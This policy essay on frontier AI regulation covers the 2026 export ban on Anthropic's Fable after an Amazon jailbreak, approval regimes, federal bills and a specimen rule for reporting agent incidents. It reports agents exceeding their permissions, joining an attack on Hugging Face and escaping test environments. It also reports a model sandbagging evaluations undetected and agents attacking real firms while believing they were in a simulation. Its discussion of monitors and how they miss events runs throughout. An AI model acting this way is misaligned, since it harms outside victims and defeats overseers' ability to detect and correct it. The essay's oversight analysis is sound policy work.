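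The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. InfoQ (2026) cited reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about the jailbreak. It also quoted White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return "as soon as possible".

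Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

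On 26 June, officials let some American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He explained publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

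### What another developer could learn from the dispute

Before Anthropic released Fable, the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the government testing did not protect Anthropic three days after the launch.

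The dispute then produced more evidence: Amazon's report, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards. Most of what the public knows about this evidence comes from Anthropic, including CAISI's judgement that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was small. Outsiders can check the comparison with weaker models most easily because they can use those models too, although they would need Amazon's prompts.

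In his explanation, Lutnick didn't identify the danger officials had seen or a test that Fable had then passed. According to 高, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August briefing asking for its evaluation criteria and the basis for the export controls. By contrast, when California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it gave its reasons in the order, and Cruise could dispute them.

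These statements don't show whether the new classifier, CAISI's verdict or Anthropic's promises ended the ban. Even if the classifier was decisive, a competitor wouldn't know how strong its own needs to be, because the 99% figure applies to only one technique.

Anthropic accepts that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first score is low if weaker models can do the same thing. A standard written by developers could be too lenient, but if the scores were published, the government would at least have to explain which score it disputed.

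The ban may also discourage developers from reporting jailbreaks they find themselves. A company that finds a similar jailbreak now has to consider whether officials might take its product off the market, even if the jailbreak adds little to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks, but its published commitments don't mention any promise from officials to be more lenient with developers that report them.

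Officials can also influence a release without issuing an order. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to 高. The same article cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who argues that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security.

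In its statement on the ban, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. The case for such a law has four premises: developers test too little on their own, requiring approval before release would make them test more, regulators could judge the results, and the extra safety would be worth the delay.

### Do developers test too little?

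The best reason to think AI developers would test too little without government review is that much of the damage from a faulty model would fall on people who aren't their customers, as when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. Suppose a test costs $20 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage. The test is worth $100 million to society. But if the developer expects to pay for only 5% of the damage, the test is worth just $5 million to the developer, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million on it.

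Anthropic's testing of Fable shows that a developer may test a model extensively without a legal requirement. But the hours spent on one model don't show whether the testing was sufficient, and customers and officials were already paying close attention to Fable's hacking abilities. The premise that developers test too little unless the law requires it is more convincing for dangers that customers don't notice, such as how a model behaves inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's containment failed in July during a test of models running inside its own systems.

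### Would a gate make them test the right thing?

In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell credit drug approval with making companies produce test results, since they can't sell a drug without them. They doubt that the method transfers easily to AI, because nobody has clearly defined what the product is. A pill sold in a pharmacy is the same as the pill tested in the trial, but an AI model's abilities depend on its safeguards, the tools it can use and any later training, possibly by another company.

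If a regulator had reviewed only the model underlying Fable and Mythos, for example, it would have had to make the same decision about both products, although one was much easier to misuse. If it had reviewed each product separately, Anthropic's new classifier might have needed approval, which would have delayed a safety improvement. A regulator could let developers strengthen safeguards without approval and review only changes that weaken them or add abilities. It would still need a rule for changes that both strengthen safeguards and add abilities, such as an update that blocks more hacking requests but also makes the model better at writing code.

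A review at release also misses what a developer does before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador's schematic for an approval regime, would therefore require the largest AI projects to get permission before large-scale training and again before deployment. Monitoring would continue afterwards. The training requirement could have covered the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if the project was large enough to qualify.

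Before training, there is no finished model to test, so a regulator can examine only the developer's security, its plans for stopping if something goes wrong, and results from smaller models. This evidence is useful, but it is closer to a safety case than to a drug trial. The main difficulties Salvador lists include specifying what makes a model ready for deployment and experimenting on models reliably.

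Keeping the standard secret can lead a company to test more. In the earlier example of repeated tests, a company that knows the regulator demands 90% confidence stops after two passes. Suppose instead that the standard is secret and the company thinks it is equally likely to be 90% or 95%. Suppose also that the regulator sees every test and a refusal is final. If the company applies after two passes, it has a 50% chance of approval. If it runs a third test first, it has an 84% chance of passing and meeting either standard, so it has a reason to keep testing.

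That works only if the developer knows which kind of test counts. A developer that doesn't know whether officials care about narrow jailbreaks, universal ones or the underlying model's abilities may spend money on the wrong tests. A regulator has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model on them. But the regulator could still publish the subjects and the pass mark, as examiners often do.

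### Could regulators judge the results?

Carpenter and Ezell's second objection is that the risks may be impossible to quantify. A trial with a thousand patients gives a fair estimate of how often a side effect will occur, because future patients will resemble those in the trial. Nobody has a comparable record of how often advanced AI models cause disasters, and attackers change their methods in response to safeguards.

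As with miles driven without a death, a clean record can't rule out a rare failure. If 10,000 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, about 300 of the next million could still succeed. Real attackers might succeed more often, because they learn from one another.

Officials could, however, answer the narrower question of whether a model can do something dangerous that existing models can't. Anthropic answered it for Amazon's technique within weeks, and CAISI tested the safeguards in the same period. A regulator that made only such comparisons would need less guesswork, but it could approve a series of small increases in danger that add up to a large one. To avoid this, it would have to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competitor.

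Even officials with enough technical ability may apply a standard inconsistently or for political reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes this criticism of the White House framework, under which the public can't see the criteria or the reasoning behind each decision. Lutnick's explanation for restoring Fable supports the concern, because almost any model could pass or fail a test of alignment with American interests, depending on who decides what those interests are.

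The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first. These centres already have staff with security clearances and don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the government's standards institute would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

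These criticisms apply more strongly to the secret arrangement of 2026 than to approval in general. A law could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, which would make it easier to expose a decision made for political reasons. But the law couldn't remove officials' discretion entirely. California's officials must decide whether an automated vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", and an AI regulator would probably need a similarly broad standard to cover unforeseen dangers.

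### Is the delay worth it?

Suppose a new model would give society $1 billion a month more in benefits than existing models. A one-month review then costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and it pays for itself if it has at least a 1% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. Drug approval involves the same trade-off between delay and harm, but drug trials take years.

Carpenter and Ezell's third objection is that AI risks can spread. A dangerous drug mostly harms the patients who take it, but a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it, and copies can cross borders. Stopping a bad release is therefore more valuable, but stopping one developer may not be enough to prevent the harm. If competitors' models would cause 60% of the damage anyway, the review in the example prevents only $40 billion of damage, and the break-even chance rises from 1% to 2.5%.

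The framework's most serious gap is that it excludes open-weight models. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall published weights, so review before release matters much more for open models.

Delay can also hurt defenders. Mythos had identified 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to InfoQ. The export controls cut off partners using Mythos 5 for defensive work as well as the people officials were worried about. An approval regime could reduce this harm by letting defenders use a model during the review, which is why the June order includes trusted partners. But the government would then choose which companies get help first, and it has not published how it chooses.

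A month's delay is also a heavier burden for a small developer that needs revenue from its next model. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval only for the largest projects, partly to limit that burden. The size threshold would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

On balance, the case for government review is strongest for a short review of the most capable models, focused on severe harm to outsiders and on abilities that existing models lack. The case for licensing AI models more generally is much weaker, because the product is harder to define and the benefit of each review is smaller. Carpenter and Ezell also allow that approval could become more practical as testing methods improve and regulators learn from other rules.

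### What the companies want

In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory testing. According to 高, OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard that replaces the states' rules, and hopes that similar laws in California, New York and Illinois will serve as the template. Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a power to block dangerous releases, but opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Google prefers a federally supervised, industry-backed body that would verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open models improve competition and security.

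Support from developers suggests they think they could afford the testing. But a large company may also gain from a requirement that its smaller competitors find harder to meet, so this support isn't independent evidence that the policy would benefit the public.

For now, the administration is relying on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to have internal controls, to have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and to have a committee of its board evaluate the auditor's reports.

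The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. If an audit finds a serious weakness, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to delay a release.

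### The federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring approval of AI models. The main proposals differ in whether they would require a company to publish evidence, submit to testing or wait for a decision.

| Proposal | Status | Evidence it would compel | Could it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Public frameworks on catastrophic risk | No such power reported; fines of up to $1 million a day |
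| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar proposal | Senate negotiations, no text published by mid-September | Possibly tests with government experts | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 | Participation in a federal testing programme | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part |

The House draft, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is closest to the existing state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would use the same $500 million revenue threshold as those laws and require similar public frameworks, covering catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased weights, critical incidents and internal use.

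Its daily fines could be much larger than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer that broke the rules for 90 days could owe $90 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $9 million, compared with $100,000 for a single violation in California. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replace them. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum.

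Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a stronger bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, so officials would need reasons that a judge could examine. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

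The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A developer that refused couldn't deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming result and still release the model, unless Congress later adopted a stricter system.

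A law that lets officials block a model's release would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because courts may treat some of what a developer publishes as protected speech. Congress would also need to define the reviewing agency's authority clearly, since judges have become less willing to infer broad powers from vague statutes. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

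## How a reporting rule for frontier AI could be built

A legislature could get better evidence from frontier developers without giving anyone the power to block a release. Most of the failures that became public in 2026 involved agents, AI models that carry out a task by running code, opening websites or using other software. These agents went beyond the tasks their developers had set, and the state laws compelled a report of almost none of the cases. A rule aimed at this one kind of failure could look like this:

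| Design choice | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent takes, or tries to take, an action outside its written permissions, even if nobody suffers harm |
| Exposure | The number of tasks, sorted by what the agent can access, and the share monitored |
| Monitoring and tests | Full monitoring of agents with sensitive access, a random sample of the rest, and planted failures to test the monitors |
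| Verification | Outside evaluators who work inside the company |
| Protection | No fine for an event reported on time, and a heavy one for concealment |
| Publication | Quarterly totals for the public, technical details for the regulator |
| Review | After two years, or sooner if outsiders keep finding events that developers missed |

The rule would cover agents that a developer runs for its own research, testing and operations, because the developer sets their permissions and holds their logs. Agents that customers run would need a separate rule, since watching them closely means reading customers' data.

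### What counts as an event

Most legal definitions of an AI incident require that someone has already been harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, although older high-risk industries routinely record them. An agent that tries a stolen password and fails has the same fault as one that gets in, so the specimen rule counts both.

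Requiring a full report every time an agent oversteps would produce many reports about trivial events, such as tidying a file that nobody asked it to touch. A developer would therefore count every event but write a full report only if an agent entered an outside system, used credentials meant for someone else, interfered with monitoring or concealed what it had done.

A developer could keep its count low by writing permissions so broad that nothing falls outside them. To prevent this, the rule would count those four actions even if the permissions allowed them, unless a named person had approved the particular action in advance. Engineers would lose some time to these approvals.

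It is also unclear how to count a failure that happens many times. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be one event or 700. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of published cases, gives a whole campaign a single record. That keeps one large attack from dominating the catalogue, but a failure rate calculated this way would hide the attack's scale. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to European rules for financial firms, which add together computer incidents that share a root cause. The specimen rule would require both the number of events and the number of causes, so the attack would appear as about 700 events with one cause.

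Misbehaviour that researchers deliberately elicit in tests should be counted separately. If researchers instruct an agent to misbehave inside a closed environment and it does, adding that to the incident total would penalise the developers that test hardest. But if the agent gets out of the environment, as happened several times in 2026, the escape should count as a real incident.

Existing security forms are a poor fit for these reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that security reporting usually assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the damaged system. When an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative, the developer is neither. The report should explain what the agent was trying to do and what allowed it to go further. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system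 and information about the tools the agent used. A three-year retention period would match California's rule for vehicle collision data. Storage costs money, and access to the logs would need limits because they may contain personal information.

### The exposure denominator

If developer A records 40 events in two million tasks and developer B records 10 in one million, B's recorded rate is half of A's. B may have a lower rate only because it monitored a smaller share of its tasks, so the regulator also needs to know how many tasks each company monitored.

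| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 million | 1 million |
| Events recorded | 40 | 10 |
| Events per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Share of tasks monitored | 90% | 20% |
| Tasks monitored | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Events per million monitored tasks | 22 | 50 |

After the correction, B's agents overstep more than twice as often as A's. B had looked safer only because it monitored so few of its tasks. The corrected difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both companies' agents overstepped at the same rate, B would record ten or more of the 50 events only about one time in 40.

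The correction assumes that unmonitored tasks fail at the same rate as monitored ones, which may be wrong. Developers often reserve their strongest monitors for the riskiest work, so B's unmonitored tasks could be safer. If unmonitored tasks at both companies fail at a quarter of the monitored rate, the overall rates are nearly equal, at 20.6 per million for A and 20 per million for B. Unmonitored tasks can also be riskier than monitored ones. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring covered nearly all agent activity, but its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

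A monitor can also miss events in the tasks it covers. If A's monitor detects 80% of those events and B's detects half, the corrected rates become 28 per million for A and 100 per million for B. A regulator therefore needs the number of tasks, the share monitored and the share of events in monitored tasks that the monitor detects, as well as the event count.

Developers don't disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. They may object that task totals would show competitors how quickly they are automating their research. The regulator could receive exact totals and publish rounded ones, which would still be enough to calculate a useful rate.

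### Which tests and monitoring are compulsory

If the rule required companies to report incidents but not to monitor for them, Company B could improve its record by monitoring even less, as carmakers can under the federal crash-reporting order.

The example rule would require a developer to monitor every task in which an agent can reach the open internet, model weights, training code or the monitoring system itself, and a random sample of all other tasks. Because the sampled tasks would not be chosen for their risk, they would show whether unmonitored tasks fail at the same rate as monitored ones.

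Such a sample has to be large. If B checked 200,000 of its 800,000 unmonitored tasks, it would expect to find ten events if they occurred at the same rate as in its monitored tasks, and two or three if they occurred at a quarter of that rate. A sample of that size would usually distinguish the two rates, but it would double the monitoring B has to pay for. A cheaper monitor could screen the sample first, at the risk of missing some events.

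To measure what share of events a monitor catches, the developer would plant known failures among ordinary tasks without warning the staff who review alerts. If the monitor flags 160 out of 200, its estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take six percentage points. The result applies only to failures like the planted ones, so the regulator or an outside evaluator should choose some of the failures to plant.

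People will still notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The rule should therefore require a channel through which employees and outsiders can report an agent's behaviour, and the developer should record who noticed each event first. The channel will also regularly bring in mistaken reports, which somebody will have to read.

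### Who checks the figures

All these figures would come from the developer, so someone else has to check them. An auditor who only confirms compliance, as in Illinois, could approve the paperwork without finding out whether a monitor works.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer's offices, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff. Outside evaluators usually test a model through a remote connection, which reveals little about the systems around the model. An embedded evaluator could run a planted failure through the live monitoring system, ask the engineers why nobody noticed it, and compare their answer with the logs.

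METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. Several developers also shared internal models and unpublished information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether the developers' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without human knowledge or permission, and judged that they plausibly did.

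After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, using AI tools that cost roughly $400,000, but they couldn't query the model involved. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate three-week exercise that found weaknesses in those systems. OpenAI says it has since patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

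Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to occasional visits because a company's models, permissions and monitors change constantly, and a scheduled visit gives the company time to prepare.

They compare this with resident inspection in other industries, such as the two or more federal inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the government, and the plant can't remove them. An evaluator invited by a developer has to worry about being invited back. The specimen rule would therefore let the regulator assign evaluators from an approved list and charge the developer a fixed fee.

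Few organisations have the expertise to do this work, so taking it on would leave evaluators less time to test models before release. Evaluators would also see trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, limits on what can be taken out of the building and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company's staff, so colleagues from outside the company should review their conclusions.

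The evaluators' findings reach the public only if the agreement allows it. Charnock and colleagues compare four options:

| What evaluators publish | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developers have the least reason to refuse | Nobody outside can tell that a review took place |
| A statement that the review took place | It exposes no weaknesses or trade secrets | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
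| A summary | Readers learn the main findings and how much access the evaluators had | Readers can't judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | Readers can examine the evidence and reasoning | It takes longer to prepare and may expose weaknesses |

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive material, but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The looser agreement for the OpenAI investigation let the company redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work.

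Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. This might persuade more companies to take part voluntarily, but the published reviews would then be skewed towards favourable ones, like the antidepressant trials in medical journals. The specimen rule leaves the clause out because participation would be compulsory, so companies would not need this incentive.

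### How a safety case could help a regulator

Unlike a count of events, a safety case addresses whether a developer's precautions are strong enough for an agent that could do serious damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the safety objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which the argument holds.

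A company can argue that a weak model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For agents that have already broken into other companies' computers, it needs a different argument, for example that their environment will contain them and that monitors will catch them if they get out.

Buhl and colleagues describe several ways a regulator could use safety cases. It could collect them for information only, to learn how developers reason before it gets stronger powers. It could use them to decide whether a developer has complied with a general duty to manage risk, or whether to grant a licence, as regulators do for nuclear plants. After an accident, it could use the safety case to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

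The specimen rule would use safety cases for information and for judging negligence, because it doesn't include a licence. The developer would have to state its assumptions as numbers where it can. If its argument depends on monitors catching 95% of attempts to reach the internet, but they catch only 80% of planted attempts, the developer would have to revise the argument or restrict the agents. A shortfall from a stated number is easier to recognise than a "material" change, the trigger that California's DMV proposed and then dropped.

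A safety case gives the developer more freedom than a list of required precautions to choose methods that suit its system, which it usually understands better than the regulator does. But reviewing a safety case takes skilled staff and considerable judgement, so two officials may reach different conclusions about the same document. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that safety cases create false assurance, and they report little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. The specimen rule therefore treats the safety case as a set of claims for evaluators to test.

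### What an honest report earns

A developer would owe no fine for an event it reported on time, because fining developers for events they report gives them a reason to stay silent. For the same reason, international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

Evaluators inside the company would also reduce the fine needed to deter concealment by helping the regulator discover more concealed events. If an honest report costs a developer $2 million in staff time and lost business, and the regulator discovers 10% of concealed events, the fine must be at least $20 million, far above the maximum in any of the state laws. If the regulator discovers half, the fine need only be $4 million.

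The protection would make developers less careful if it had no limits. It would therefore end if the same cause produced another event after an agreed deadline for repairs, and it wouldn't stop victims from suing. Some developers would hesitate to report an event that could lead to a large lawsuit, so the fine for concealment would also have to outweigh that risk.

### What the public sees

Each quarter the regulator would publish a table showing every developer's events by severity, the number of separate causes, the rounded number of tasks, the share of tasks monitored and the monitors' catch rate. Journalists and customers will compare companies whatever the regulator advises, as they did with California's disengagement reports, so the table should include the figures they need to do so fairly. Some readers will still look only at the event count, which will be higher for a company with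 good monitoring than for a careless competitor.

The figures would also be hard to interpret without some information about what the agents do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers could disclose about models they use for their own research and operations. The list covers what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and how it governs their use. SB 53 already requires regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't specify that they must contain this information.

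If a developer will disclose only a little, they would give priority to four items:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is the most revealing, because an agent that can alter the training of the next model may pass a fault on to it before anyone finds the fault. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

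Publishing some of this information could do harm. News that a developer had suddenly shifted computing power towards internal research might prompt competitors to speed up, as warnings do in Ding's model, so developers should give the regulator that figure in confidence. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues also accept that outsiders can't easily verify these reports, and that pressure to publish may discourage a developer from examining its own practices too closely. Compulsory tests and embedded evaluators would reduce both problems, so a disclosure duty alone would be a weak substitute for the rest of the specimen rule.

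### When the metric changes

California collected disengagement reports for twelve years before replacing them. AI changes too quickly for a regulator to wait that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Under the specimen rule, the reporting form would expire after two years unless the regulator published an analysis of what the reports had shown and why the measures were still useful.

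Monitoring may stop working before then. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. A falling count could then mean that monitors are missing more events. If monitors start missing planted failures, or outsiders repeatedly discover events that developers hadn't reported, the regulator should review the measures early.

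Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators should begin mostly with broad principles and make them more specific over time, because detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The specimen rule is more detailed than they recommend because companies can't produce comparable rates unless they all use the same definitions. Companies would still be able to choose how to build their monitors and contain their agents.

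Revising the measures often makes trends harder to follow. When the regulator replaces a measure, developers should report both the old and the new one for at least two quarters, so that analysts can tell a change in the agents from a change in the form. This adds work for developers, but only for a short time.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Tasks given to AI agents vary much more than miles of city driving, which are similar enough in Phoenix and Los Angeles for a rough comparison. One task may take thirty seconds, while another takes two days and gives the agent access to the company's most sensitive systems. If developer A's tasks last an hour on average and developer B's last four, the corrected rates of 22 and 50 events per million tasks become 22 and 12.5 per million hours, and B looks safer again. It isn't obvious whether tasks or hours are the better denominator. Sorting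 tasks by length and access helps, but it leaves fewer events in each group, and the companies may still give their agents quite different work.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI found that one of its Astra models could, when instructed, deliberately do badly on evaluations without alerting even monitors built to detect this. That doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, but it makes a good test result less reassuring. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real companies while treating them as part of a simulation. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, but investigators could find the instructions in the software. A model can learn to distinguish a test from ordinary use without anyone writing such instructions.

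Minor car crashes are useful to count because they often have the same causes as serious ones. An AI agent's worst failures may not be preceded by minor ones. An agent capable of copying its own weights to an outside computer and hiding the evidence might never have caused a recorded event before. As with fatal crashes, it would take too long to build a clean record that shows these failures are rare. At two million tasks a quarter, a developer would need more than 37 years without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that one happens less than once in 100 million tasks. A regulator could use counts from the specimen rule to find careless agents and weak monitors fairly quickly, but not to rule out a rare disaster.

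Publishing incident reports is also riskier for frontier AI than for robotaxis. The description of a robotaxi crash rarely helps anyone cause another, but a precise account of how an agent escaped or got past a monitor could serve as instructions for attackers, and later models could learn from it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well eight AI systems resist known jailbreaks, deals with the same problem. It gives the results, including a rise in unsafe responses from 11% to 19% under attack, but withholds the prompts and code and reserves the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. A regulator could handle incident reports the same way. Everyone else would then have to trust the small group with access, and independent researchers could not check for mistakes that group had missed.
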